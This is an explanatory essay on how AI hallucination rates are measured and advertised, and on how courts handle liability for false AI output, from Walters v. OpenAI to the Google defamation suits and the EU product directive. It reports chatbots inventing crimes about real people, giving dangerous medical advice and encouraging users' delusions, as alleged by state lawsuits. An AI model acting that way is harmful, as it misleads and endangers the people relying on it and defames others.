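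Pieces had generated 5.4 million summaries by September 2024, but that figure does not show how many were checked for hallucinations. The 2023 announcement does not give the number checked either. It quotes a hospital's chief medical officer on how rarely clinicians edited the summaries. This is weak evidence of accuracy, because doctors in the experiment by Biro and colleagues sent more than a third of the faulty drafts unedited.

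Repeated summaries of the same patient also provide less evidence than the formula assumes. If the software misreads a record once, it may well do so again, so the errors are not independent. The first million summaries covered about 72,000 patients, or about 14 each. Randomly sampling patients and taking one summary from each would avoid this problem.

Published human checks are far smaller than 300,000. Asgari and colleagues had clinicians check 12,999 sentences from about 450 notes written by GPT-4. Their company, TORTUS, describes this as one of the largest manual evaluations of its kind. Even if every note had been flawless, the result would have supported only a claim that the error rate was below about 1 in 150 notes.

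Software can make a larger check practical, because people have to review only the notes it flags. TORTUS has run its automatic hallucination detector on more than 500,000 consultations. If a detector catches a share *s* of severe hallucinations, and people find none among its flags, the rule becomes *p* ≈ 3/(*s* × *n*). With a detector that catches half of them, a company would need about 600,000 consultations to support a rate below 1 in 100,000. But the company would first have to measure *s* on notes with known severe errors, because a detector that catches most small errors may still miss the dangerous ones.

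### What counts as severe

Companies have good reason to count severe errors separately. Reiter (2025), in *Defining hallucination is not straightforward*, gives the example of a program that summarises a consultation. Wrongly reporting that the patient was vomiting could lead to the wrong care, but wrongly reporting that the patient's wife was vomiting probably will not matter. Doshi (2026) similarly criticises the usual metrics for treating all errors as equally severe.

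Each developer judges the seriousness of an error differently. Asgari and colleagues count an error as major if it could change the diagnosis or treatment when left uncorrected. Abridge, which also sells AI scribes, sorts unsupported claims into major, moderate and minimal, and separately rates how well the transcript supports each claim. Doshi scores the wording instead, looking for treatment instructions, contraindications, signs of urgency and high-risk drugs. An invented "no masses found" contains none of these, so it might score as low-risk even though it could delay a cancer diagnosis.

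Suppose a company's 100,000 summaries contain 1,000 hallucinations. If 44% of those hallucinations were major, as in the notes that Asgari and colleagues studied, the rate of major hallucinations would be 440 in 100,000, or 0.44%. If the company counted only hallucinations likely to cause death or permanent injury even after a doctor had read the summary, it might find one. It could then advertise a severe hallucination rate of 1 in 100,000 for the same summaries.

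A low error rate can also depend on human supervision. Pieces attributed its results partly to "human-in-the-loop supervision". If staff correct some of the summaries before the errors are counted, the rate reflects their work as well as the software's, and it could rise if they have less time per summary.

In the Davis pilot, doctors gave 5.3% of an AI scribe's drafts one of the two highest ratings for potential harm, about 5,000 times the rate Pieces advertised. The figures are not directly comparable, because the Davis doctors rated omissions and other errors as well as hallucinations, and a scribe works from speech. But the gap is so large that differences in definitions and counting methods probably explain much of it.

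### Accuracy claims before the FTC

The FTC has challenged accuracy claims about other AI products. Workado sold software to detect AI-written text and advertised it as 98% accurate. In April 2025, the FTC alleged that independent testing had found an accuracy of only 53% on general text. The model had been trained for academic writing, so it was poorly suited to the blog posts and web pages that customers might check. Under a settlement finalized that August, Workado must have reliable evidence for any accuracy claim when it makes the claim, and must keep that evidence.

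DoNotPay, a legal chatbot company, advertised "the world's first robot lawyer". In September 2024, the FTC alleged that the company had never tested whether the chatbot's work matched a human lawyer's. DoNotPay agreed to pay $193,000 and to stop making such claims without evidence.

Both companies settled, so these cases set no precedent on how many checks an error rate needs, but they do indicate what the regulator looks for. Workado's case is more useful to buyers of legal and medical tools, because a rate measured on one kind of text may be far too favourable for another. For example, a hallucination rate for summaries of short outpatient visits would be poor support for a claim about intensive care.

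### "Hallucination-free" citations

LexisNexis advertised "linked hallucination-free legal citations", which amounts to claiming a hallucination rate of zero. No sample can prove that a rate is exactly zero. Even if a tool answered all 202 questions in the test by Magesh and colleagues without a hallucination, the rule of three would support only the claim that its rate is below about 1.5%.

Under a narrow definition, though, the company does not need a sample. It can write software that displays a linked citation only if the document is in its database, and an auditor can confirm the claim by inspecting the software and testing the links. This design cannot guarantee that a real case supports the sentence it follows, and a single misgrounded answer disproves the broader claim. Magesh and colleagues found hallucinations in 17% of the tool's answers.

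The FTC judges an advertising claim by how a reasonable member of its intended audience would understand it, so a literally true claim can still mislead. A lawyer could reasonably expect a "hallucination-free" citation to support the point it accompanies, since that is the purpose of a citation. LexisNexis could argue that lawyers know a working link does not make a case sound authority. It could avoid the ambiguity by claiming only that "every linked case exists in our database."

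### 52.5% fewer than what?

On May 5, 2026, OpenAI made GPT-5.5 Instant the default model in ChatGPT. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant* (2026) reports that the new model made 52.5% fewer hallucinated claims than its predecessor, GPT-5.3 Instant, on high-stakes prompts in areas such as medicine, law and finance. The announcement doesn't give GPT-5.3 Instant's hallucination rate, and the table shows why that matters. The table's last two columns assume ten claims per answer and independent errors.

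| Claim-level rate before | Claim-level rate after | Answers with an error before | Answers with an error after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 9.5% | 89% | 63% |
| 2% | 0.95% | 18% | 9% |

Both rows fit the announcement. After the improvement, most answers in the first row still contain an error, compared with about one in eleven in the second. The share of answers with an error falls by half in the second row but by less than a third in the first, because an answer that had several errors often still has one.

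OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026), a technical document published the same day, explains the test. OpenAI chose difficult medical, legal and financial prompts and used an AI judge with web access to find factual errors. The card charts both claim-level and answer-level error rates, and warns that they do not reflect how often ChatGPT makes errors in everyday use. Anyone who repeats the 52.5% figure should therefore add that it comes from deliberately hard prompts.

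"Fewer hallucinated claims" could also mean a lower count rather than a lower rate. A model that writes half as many claims at the same error rate will make half as many errors. Shorter answers probably don't explain the reduction, because the test measures the percentage of claims with errors. On HealthBench, a separate medical test, GPT-5.5 Instant's answers were slightly longer than its predecessor's.

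The choice of prompts can exaggerate an improvement. Suppose an old model and a new one each fail on ten of 100 questions, but only one question is among both models' failures. The new model would make 90% fewer errors on a test made up of the old model's ten failures, even though the two are equally accurate overall. OpenAI also reports a 37.3% reduction in inaccurate claims on conversations that users had flagged for errors. Those users were talking to earlier models, so this effect may have inflated the figure. The same effect could also have influenced the high-stakes result if OpenAI picked prompts on which earlier models had done badly.

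The AI judge's errors can instead make the relative reduction look smaller than it is. If the judge wrongly flags the same share of sound claims from both models, it adds a similar amount to both error rates.

In August 2026, OpenAI replaced GPT-5.5 Instant with two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Luna. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026) reports that each reduced factual errors on high-stakes prompts by roughly 60% or more compared with GPT-5.5 Instant. If the prompts and the judge stayed the same, two successive cuts of 52.5% and 60% would leave 19% of the original errors. That is a large improvement from any starting point, but the final error rate would be 3.8% if the first model was wrong in 20% of its claims, and 0.38% if it was wrong in 2%.

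### Why outsiders struggle to check

An outsider needs far fewer checks to challenge a very low error rate than to confirm it. If the true rate is 1 in 100,000, the chance of finding a severe hallucination in 300 randomly chosen summaries is about 0.3%, so a single confirmed case would be strong evidence against the claim. Getting access to 300 summaries and the records behind them is the harder part.

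Patient records are confidential, so researchers need a hospital's cooperation to compare a summary with its source. Legal research tools require a subscription, and the company can refuse to sell one, as Thomson Reuters at first refused Magesh and colleagues. Companies can also stay out of public comparisons, as Thomson Reuters and LexisNexis did with the Vals AI test.

Some software licences forbid customers from publishing test results without the seller's permission. Lawyers call these terms "DeWitt clauses", after David DeWitt, a computer scientist whose tests in the early 1980s made Oracle's database look slow. A hospital bound by such a clause could measure a tool's error rate but not warn other hospitals about it. US rules stop developers of certified health-record software from preventing users from discussing their experience with it, but these rules may not cover uncertified AI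 products.

Outside testers may end up measuring a different product from the one customers use. Pieces customised its output for each customer, so a rate from one hospital might not apply to the next. GPT-5.5 Instant was updated in May and June 2026 and was no longer the default by August. A research team could easily take more than three months to recruit reviewers and publish its results. Companies can test a new version before release, so their own figures are the most current available and often the only ones.

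Pieces went further than most companies by guaranteeing its hallucination rate in its contracts. A guarantee gives the seller a reason not to exaggerate, but a hospital can enforce the guarantee only if it finds the errors and the contract defines them clearly.

### What a buyer needs to read a published rate

A buyer cannot interpret an error rate without the following information:

- the definition of an error, and of a severe one, with examples
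- whether the rate is per claim, per answer or per document
- how many outputs the company checked, how it chose them and how many errors it found
- who or what did the checking, what they compared the output with, and how many known errors they missed
- the version and dates, and whether people had corrected the output first
- for any relative improvement, the rate before and after

A company could state all of this in a short paragraph. For example, it could say that two doctors compared 6,000 randomly chosen summaries, one per patient, with the full records, and that the summaries came from the current version, before any human correction. The statement could add that the doctors found three hallucinations that could have changed treatment, a rate of 0.05%, and that the true rate is probably below 0.13%. The company would still need to report how many planted errors the doctors missed.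 At five minutes per summary, the check would take each doctor 500 hours, which is expensive but realistic for a company that sells to large hospitals.

A hospital can also check 300 of its own summaries in about 25 hours, during a trial period before it signs a long contract. If the tool makes a severe error in 1% of summaries, careful reviewers have a 95% chance of finding at least one.

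## When is a publisher liable for false advice?

If a publisher obeys every rule on disclosure and advertising but its advice still injures someone, that person needs a legal claim that covers the harm. Under strict product liability, a manufacturer must pay for injuries from a defective product even if it took every possible care. A negligence claim succeeds only if the publisher had a duty to take care and failed to do so. Defamation law protects the person a false statement describes, not the reader who relied on it.

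Courts worked out how these claims apply to information long before chatbots existed, in cases about books, flight charts and newspapers.

### A mushroom guide and a flight chart

In 1988, two people used *The Encyclopedia of Mushrooms* to pick wild mushrooms, ate them, and became so ill that both needed liver transplants. They blamed errors in the book and sued Putnam, its American publisher. Putnam had bought finished copies from a British company and had neither written nor edited the text.

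In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, ruled for the publisher. It reasoned that a book's paper and print may count as a product, but the ideas in it do not. The court feared that strict liability for words would stop people from sharing what they know. The readers who sued proposed limiting strict liability to instructions for dangerous activities, but the court saw no clear line between a book on how to exercise and one on how to live a good life.

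The negligence claim failed because a publisher has no duty to investigate whether its books are accurate. Putnam also did not have to print a warning, because it would have had to check the text to know what to warn about. The court cited similar rulings on a nursing textbook, a diet book and inaccurate financial publications.

*Winter* does not rule out all liability for false advice. The court did not decide whether the authors were liable, because they were not defendants. It also accepted that a publisher can take on a duty to check, and cited a case in which the owner of *Good Housekeeping* was liable for a defective product that carried the magazine's seal. A legal publisher that promises that a person will check every AI answer would be easier to sue than one that makes no such promise.

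Flight charts are also printed information, but courts have treated them as products. LexPlug's *Saloomey v. Jeppesen & Co* summarizes a 1983 appeals court decision about a pilot whose chart gave wrong information about an airport in West Virginia. The court held that mass-produced navigational charts are products. Spatial Law (2008) describes a later crash case, *Brocklesby*, in which the same publisher had used data from the Federal Aviation Administration and argued that it should not be strictly liable for defects in that data. The court still held that the chart was a product.

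The judges in *Winter* explained the difference by comparing a chart to a compass. A compass can injure its owner by exploding or by malfunctioning and leading the owner over a cliff. The mushroom guide, they said, was more like a book about how to use a compass. They added that software that fails to produce the result it was designed for might also count as a product. That remark was not needed to decide the case, so it does not bind later courts, but people suing AI companies have reason to quote it.

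### A newsletter and a telephone hotline

US law on investment advice instead distinguishes advice to the public from advice to a particular client. After Christopher Lowe was convicted of offences that included misappropriating a client's funds, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) revoked his company's registration as an investment adviser in 1981. He kept publishing newsletters that recommended particular stocks, and the SEC asked a court to stop him.

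In *Lowe v. SEC* (1985), the U.S. Supreme Court held that Lowe, who published investment newsletters, did not need to register as an investment adviser. The law exempts genuine publications of general and regular circulation, and his newsletters offered no advice "attuned to any specific portfolio or to any client's particular needs". Recommending a specific stock did not make the advice personal, because every subscriber received the same recommendation.

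Lowe had also advertised a telephone hotline for subscribers. A lower court barred him from giving them information by telephone, by individual letter or in person, and he did not challenge the ban on a hotline for personal advice. He could therefore publish stock tips to thousands of people but could not discuss those tips with individual subscribers.

*Lowe* concerns who must register as an investment adviser. It does not address liability for mistakes, and nobody claimed that Lowe's newsletters contained false information. But registered advisers owe legal duties to their clients, so an answer tailored to one person's circumstances is more likely to carry a duty of care than a general one.

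### Hours instead of minutes

On December 31, 2016, an Austrian newspaper published a column advising readers with rheumatism to apply grated horseradish for two to five hours, when the columnist had meant minutes. One reader left it on her ankle for about three hours, had a toxic skin reaction and sued the newspaper's publisher.

Austria's Supreme Court asked the Court of Justice of the European Union whether a newspaper that printed wrong advice about horseradish was a defective product. The court ruled in *Judgment in Case C-65/20 KRONE* (2021) that it was not. It classed the advice as a service and the newspaper as merely its medium, so neither the publisher nor the author was strictly liable under the EU's product liability directive.

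Despite the ruling, the reader could still bring a claim under national law if, for example, she could prove that the publisher was at fault. For someone with a serious injury, the need to prove fault can decide the case, because the publisher usually has the evidence of how the error happened.

### Where a chatbot's answer fits

A woman might tell a chatbot her weight, kidney function and medications, then ask how much of a painkiller she can safely take. The answer concerns her alone, so it resembles Lowe's hotline more than his newsletter. If it gives a dose, she will use the number much as a pilot uses an altitude on a chart. The chatbot company's own software also generated the answer, whereas Putnam only distributed a book that others had written.

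The company could reply that its answer consists of words, which she can question or ignore. The chatbot also writes poems and explains history, so a court would struggle to identify a single result it was designed to produce. A special rule for dangerous answers would require a court to draw the kind of line that the judges in *Winter* refused to draw. Nobody at the company knows her or has agreed to advise her. Strict liability might also lead the company to block all medical questions, including those the chatbot would have answered correctly.

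These replies are weak for software with a narrow purpose. A program sold to calculate doses has an obvious intended result, so a wrong dose is a malfunction. The replies are stronger for a general chatbot asked whether a diet is sensible, because its answer is closer to the opinion in a diet book.

An answer is not a product merely because it is personal. A doctor's advice is highly personal, and the law treats it as a service. Whether an answer is personal matters more in a negligence claim, where the question is whether the company owed the user a duty of care. The argument that spared Putnam such a duty also fits an AI company less well. The company can test its chatbot on thousands of questions before releasing it, even though no one can check an answer before the user asks the question. A duty to test would be far less demanding than a guarantee that every answer is right.

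### The airline that answered for its chatbot

A company is easier to hold responsible for answers about its own business. *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024) is a small-claims decision by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal. On November 11, 2022, the airline's chatbot told Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had died, that travellers could buy a ticket and apply for the reduced bereavement fare within 90 days. The airline's policy did not allow applications after travel, and the chatbot's reply linked to a page stating this policy.

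Moffatt claimed negligent misrepresentation, also called negligent misstatement. The claim has five elements, all of which the tribunal found proved:

- **Duty of care:** Air Canada owed one to Moffatt because it was selling a service to a consumer.
- **False or misleading statement:** The chatbot's account of the refund rules contradicted the policy.
- **Negligence:** The airline had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate.
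- **Reasonable reliance:** Moffatt had no reason to trust one part of the website less than another.
- **Damage:** Moffatt paid full fare for flights that they would not otherwise have taken at that price.

Air Canada argued it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal called this "a remarkable submission" and held the airline responsible for everything on its website. The airline also relied on its contract terms but never produced them, so the decision does not show whether a well-drafted exclusion would have worked.

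Moffatt had paid C$1,630.36 for two flights that would have cost C$979.48 at the reduced fare. The tribunal awarded the difference of C$650.88 plus interest and fees, for a total of C$812.02.

The decision is a weak precedent. Hedley (2024), in *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, calls it a low-level decision that analyses the problem rather superficially. The chatbot may not have used a language model, since Air Canada gave no information about how it worked and the conversation took place almost three weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT. But the tribunal's reasoning did not depend on the technology, and it would apply at least as well to a bank whose chatbot misstates the bank's overdraft fees.

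The reasoning in *Moffatt* is harder to apply if the passenger puts the same question to ChatGPT. OpenAI does not sell the flight or set the refund policy, so a court could not infer a duty from the ticket sale. Relying on ChatGPT would also be less reasonable when the airline publishes its own policy. A paying subscriber might argue that the subscription creates a duty, but the case doesn't settle that.

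### An invented embezzlement

Most court decisions about language models' false statements concern defamation. In the United States, a claimant generally has to show that the defendant communicated a false statement of fact about them to someone else, that the defendant was at fault and that the statement harmed their reputation. A private person normally has to prove at least negligence. A public figure has to prove "actual malice", meaning the defendant knew the statement was false or seriously doubted it.

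Loeb & Loeb's *Walters v. OpenAI, L.L.C* (2025) summarises the best-known case. Frederick Riehl, a journalist, asked ChatGPT about a lawsuit that a gun-rights foundation had brought against Washington state's attorney general. ChatGPT accurately summarised passages that he pasted in from the complaint. When he gave it a link instead, it replied that it could not open the document. He kept trying, and it eventually produced a false summary, which said that the radio host Mark Walters was accused of embezzling the foundation's money. Riehl established within about 90 minutes that this was untrue.

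Walters sued OpenAI, and a Georgia court ruled against him in May 2025, without a trial, on three independent grounds:

- No reasonable reader in Riehl's position would have taken the output as fact. ChatGPT had told him that it could not read the document, OpenAI's terms warned of errors, and Riehl knew from experience that it made things up.
- Walters did not prove fault. He offered no evidence of what a careful company would have done differently, and did not rebut OpenAI's expert, who testified that the company led the industry in reducing such errors.
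- Walters admitted that he had suffered no harm.

According to the ABA Journal, Walters' lawyer argued that a prudent person would not release a system that invents false statements about people. The judge answered that knowing a system can make mistakes is not negligence. Otherwise, a company would be strictly liable for every false statement, however careful it had been.

This part of the ruling is a persuasive account of negligence law, but it makes the comparison with other companies very important. *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination*, on Eric Goldman's blog, points out that OpenAI is big enough to set the industry standard by which courts would judge it. A smaller company may not be able to meet that standard. A claimant with a better-prepared case could instead ask whether OpenAI had left out an affordable safeguard, such as making the model decline to answer when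 it can't open a document.

The role of the warnings is more doubtful. According to Eric Goldman's blog, there is little point in suing over AI defamation if general disclaimers are enough to defeat a claim. The Georgia ruling doesn't establish that they are enough, because Riehl also received a specific warning and could compare the summary with the real complaint. An ordinary reader who sees only the standard warning about possible mistakes is in a different position, especially since that warning doesn't show which answers are wrong.

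### Suits against Google, Microsoft and Meta

Later cases involve readers who knew less than Riehl, and claimants who say they lost business or complained repeatedly. The table draws on Quinn Emanuel's *Defamation in the AI Era*, Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026) and Bot Mutiny's *Keene Amends Defamation Suit Against Google* (2026). No court has yet decided whether any of these companies defamed the claimant.

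| Case | Statement the claimant complains of | Latest reported stage |
|---|---|---|
| *Battle v. Microsoft* | Bing merged an aerospace educator with a convicted terrorist of almost the same name | Sent to private arbitration, October 2024 |
| *Starbuck v. Meta* | A chatbot linked an activist to the January 6 attack on the US Capitol | Settled, August 2025 |
| *LTL LED v. Google* | An AI Overview stated that Minnesota's attorney general had sued a solar company | Returned to state court, January 2026 |
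| *Starbuck v. Google* | The Bard chatbot made false accusations of sexual assault | Judge refused to dismiss, July 2026 |
| *Keene v. Google* | AI Overviews stated that an author was serving a life sentence for murder | Part of the case allowed to proceed, September 2026; new complaint, October 2026 |

An AI Overview is the summary that Google places above its search results. The solar company, which trades as Wolf River Electric, says customers cancelled contracts after reading one. It reports documented cancellations worth hundreds of thousands of dollars and claims $110 million to $210 million in total. Even if it wins, it may struggle to prove losses so much larger than the cancellations. But unlike Walters, it says it lost customers, and the Overview cited sources that made the false statement look reliable.

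James Keene's complaint relies heavily on notice. He says he told Google about the errors in May 2025, received a private apology, and then found new false statements about himself in June, July and September 2026. Quinn Emanuel notes that courts normally assess fault at the time of publication, so a later complaint does not prove earlier fault. But each chatbot answer or search summary is a new publication. A company that keeps producing the same accusation after receiving a correction can less easily claim that it did not know. Keene's case is somewhat harder to make because some of the later statements differ from those he first reported.

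Google argued that its Overviews were not statements of fact and pointed to a disclaimer that AI may make mistakes. Bot Mutiny reports that the judge could not resolve the point at that stage because the parties disputed whether any disclaimer had appeared.

In *Starbuck v. Google*, the activist Robby Starbuck also alleges that Google deliberately built bias against him into its model, and he says the chatbot produced statements to that effect. Judge Meghan Adams would not rule out, before seeing any evidence, that the system could examine its own programming. Her caution is reasonable at the dismissal stage, when a judge largely has to assume that the claimant's allegations are true. But the chatbot's account is poor evidence, because a model that produces false accusations of crimes can also produce a false explanation of how its makers trained it.

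Quinn Emanuel warns that anyone who republishes a false AI statement can face a claim, as well as the AI company, and that the saved prompts and answers may show whether they had reason to doubt it. A newspaper that printed ChatGPT's accusation against Walters could not have relied on Riehl's scepticism in its defence, because its readers would have had no reason to doubt the accusation.

### A German court takes a different view

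On May 28, 2026, a regional court in Munich ordered Google to stop showing false statements about a publishing house. An AI Overview had described the publisher as running subscription scams (Vetrugno, 2026, *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?*). German law gives search engine operators some protection from liability for results that link to other people's pages. The court treated the Overview as Google's own content and denied Google that protection (LG München I, 2026).

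Google argued that users know not to trust AI blindly. The court answered that a reader's ability to disprove a statement through further research does not normally excuse whoever made it. In Georgia, by contrast, the reader's ability to check counted in OpenAI's favour.

Walters sued for damages, which required fault. The German publisher instead asked for an interim injunction, an order to stop while the dispute continues. German law does not require fault for such an order, so the ruling does not show that Google would owe the publisher damages.

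### Does Section 230 protect text the company's system wrote?

Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996 gives US websites a defence that newspapers lack, by barring courts from treating an online service as the publisher or speaker of information from "another information content provider". Schneier on Security's *AI and Liability* compares phone companies, which traditionally are not liable for what callers say, with newspapers, which traditionally are liable for what they choose to print. Section 230 gives websites much of the phone company's protection even though they select and arrange content, as newspapers do.

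The defence depends on who created the information, and anyone "responsible, in whole or in part" for creating or developing it counts as an information content provider. Eugene Volokh's *Large Libel Models* (2026) argues that Google could therefore be liable for its AI's statements even though the same law protects its ordinary search results. Daily Journal's *Defamation by chatbot* takes the same view and reports that no court had explicitly extended the immunity to generative AI. Quinn Emanuel calls the question unsettled.

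An AI company's best counterargument is that other people supply the material, since the user writes the prompt and the facts may come from a website. This is fairly convincing if the system copies a false sentence word for word from a page it names, but much less so if the system adds the falsehood. Keene alleges that Google cited Wikipedia for his supposed life sentence, although the Wikipedia article said no such thing. If he is right, the accusation came from Google's system and not from another provider.

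Whether a model fabricated a claim or copied it faithfully could therefore matter as much in court as it does in measuring hallucination rates. Most answers fall somewhere between the two, because a model paraphrases and combines its sources. Bing's summary of the two Battles appears to have joined true facts about each man with the word "however", creating a falsehood that need not have appeared on any website.

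If a company lost Section 230's protection, the claimant would still have to prove the rest of the case, including fault. In *Walters*, OpenAI won under ordinary defamation law.

### State lawsuits and unlicensed advice

States can sue without waiting for an injured person to prove a loss. Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026, and eight more state attorneys general followed on October 14, according to Tech Policy Press's *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026). They allege that the company presented ChatGPT as safe when it was not, especially for children. The complaints include claims that ChatGPT gave dangerous medical advice and encouraged delusions. OpenAI defends its safety measures. Where the states' claims rest on how OpenAI described ChatGPT, a court does not need to decide whether a chatbot's answer is a product.

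A plaintiff can also argue that a chatbot practises law or medicine without a licence. In *MillerKing v. DoNotPay*, an Illinois law firm made that claim against DoNotPay, which had advertised a "robot lawyer". A federal judge dismissed the case in November 2023 because the firm had not shown that DoNotPay had harmed it, and did not decide the licensing question. In March 2026, the insurer Nippon Life sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had practised law by helping a woman try to reopen a disability dispute she had already settled.

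A licensing claim can succeed even if the advice is correct, because an unlicensed person may not practise law at all. A broad ban would therefore block not only false answers but also accurate help for people who cannot afford a lawyer. *Lowe* suggests that licensing rules might not cover a general explanation of eviction law, which resembles a newsletter. Advice on how a particular tenant should answer a particular notice is much closer to what a lawyer does. AI companies would probably also argue that the First Amendment protects both.

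Some states have passed narrower rules. Illinois has barred AI from conducting therapy since August 2025, with fines of up to $10,000 per violation. California's AB 489, in force since January 2026, forbids AI products from using titles or phrases that falsely imply a health care licence. A New York bill, S7263, as introduced in 2025, would go further by letting users sue over chatbot advice that only a licensed professional may give. Notifying users that they are talking to a machine would not protect the operator.

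### Software as a product in the EU

The EU rules behind the *Krone* ruling will change under the revised Product Liability Directive (2024/2853), which applies to products put on the market after December 9, 2026. It expressly makes software a product, including AI systems that people use over the internet. An injured person still has to prove a defect, damage and a causal link, but not fault. If technical complexity makes the proof excessively difficult, a court can presume a defect or causal link that the claimant has shown to be likely.

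The directive's introductory text also states that information is not a product, and that the rules should not apply to the content of digital files such as e-books. A wrong dose in an e-book is therefore outside the directive, just as the horseradish advice was outside the old one. It is unclear whether the directive covers a wrong dose from a chatbot. The company can argue that information caused the harm, while the patient can argue that the information was the output of defective software, much like a false position from a faulty navigation system.

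The patient's argument seems better, at least for a medical tool. In *Krone*, the advice was separate from the newspaper, which would have been the same newspaper with a different column. A chatbot's purpose is to produce answers, so a tendency to invent doses is hard to separate from the software. The company would have a stronger argument if the chatbot were a general one, and no court has applied the new directive to this question.

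Warnings should carry less weight under the directive than they did in *Walters*. The directive's introductory text states that a warning alone cannot make an otherwise defective product safe, and a company cannot exclude its liability by contract.

The directive covers death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to private property and the loss of personal data, but not purely financial loss. It could help a patient who took the wrong dose, but not a saver who followed bad tax advice or a passenger in Moffatt's position. The saver's and passenger's claims depend on contract, consumer law and national negligence rules, because the European Commission withdrew its separate proposal on fault-based liability for AI in 2025.
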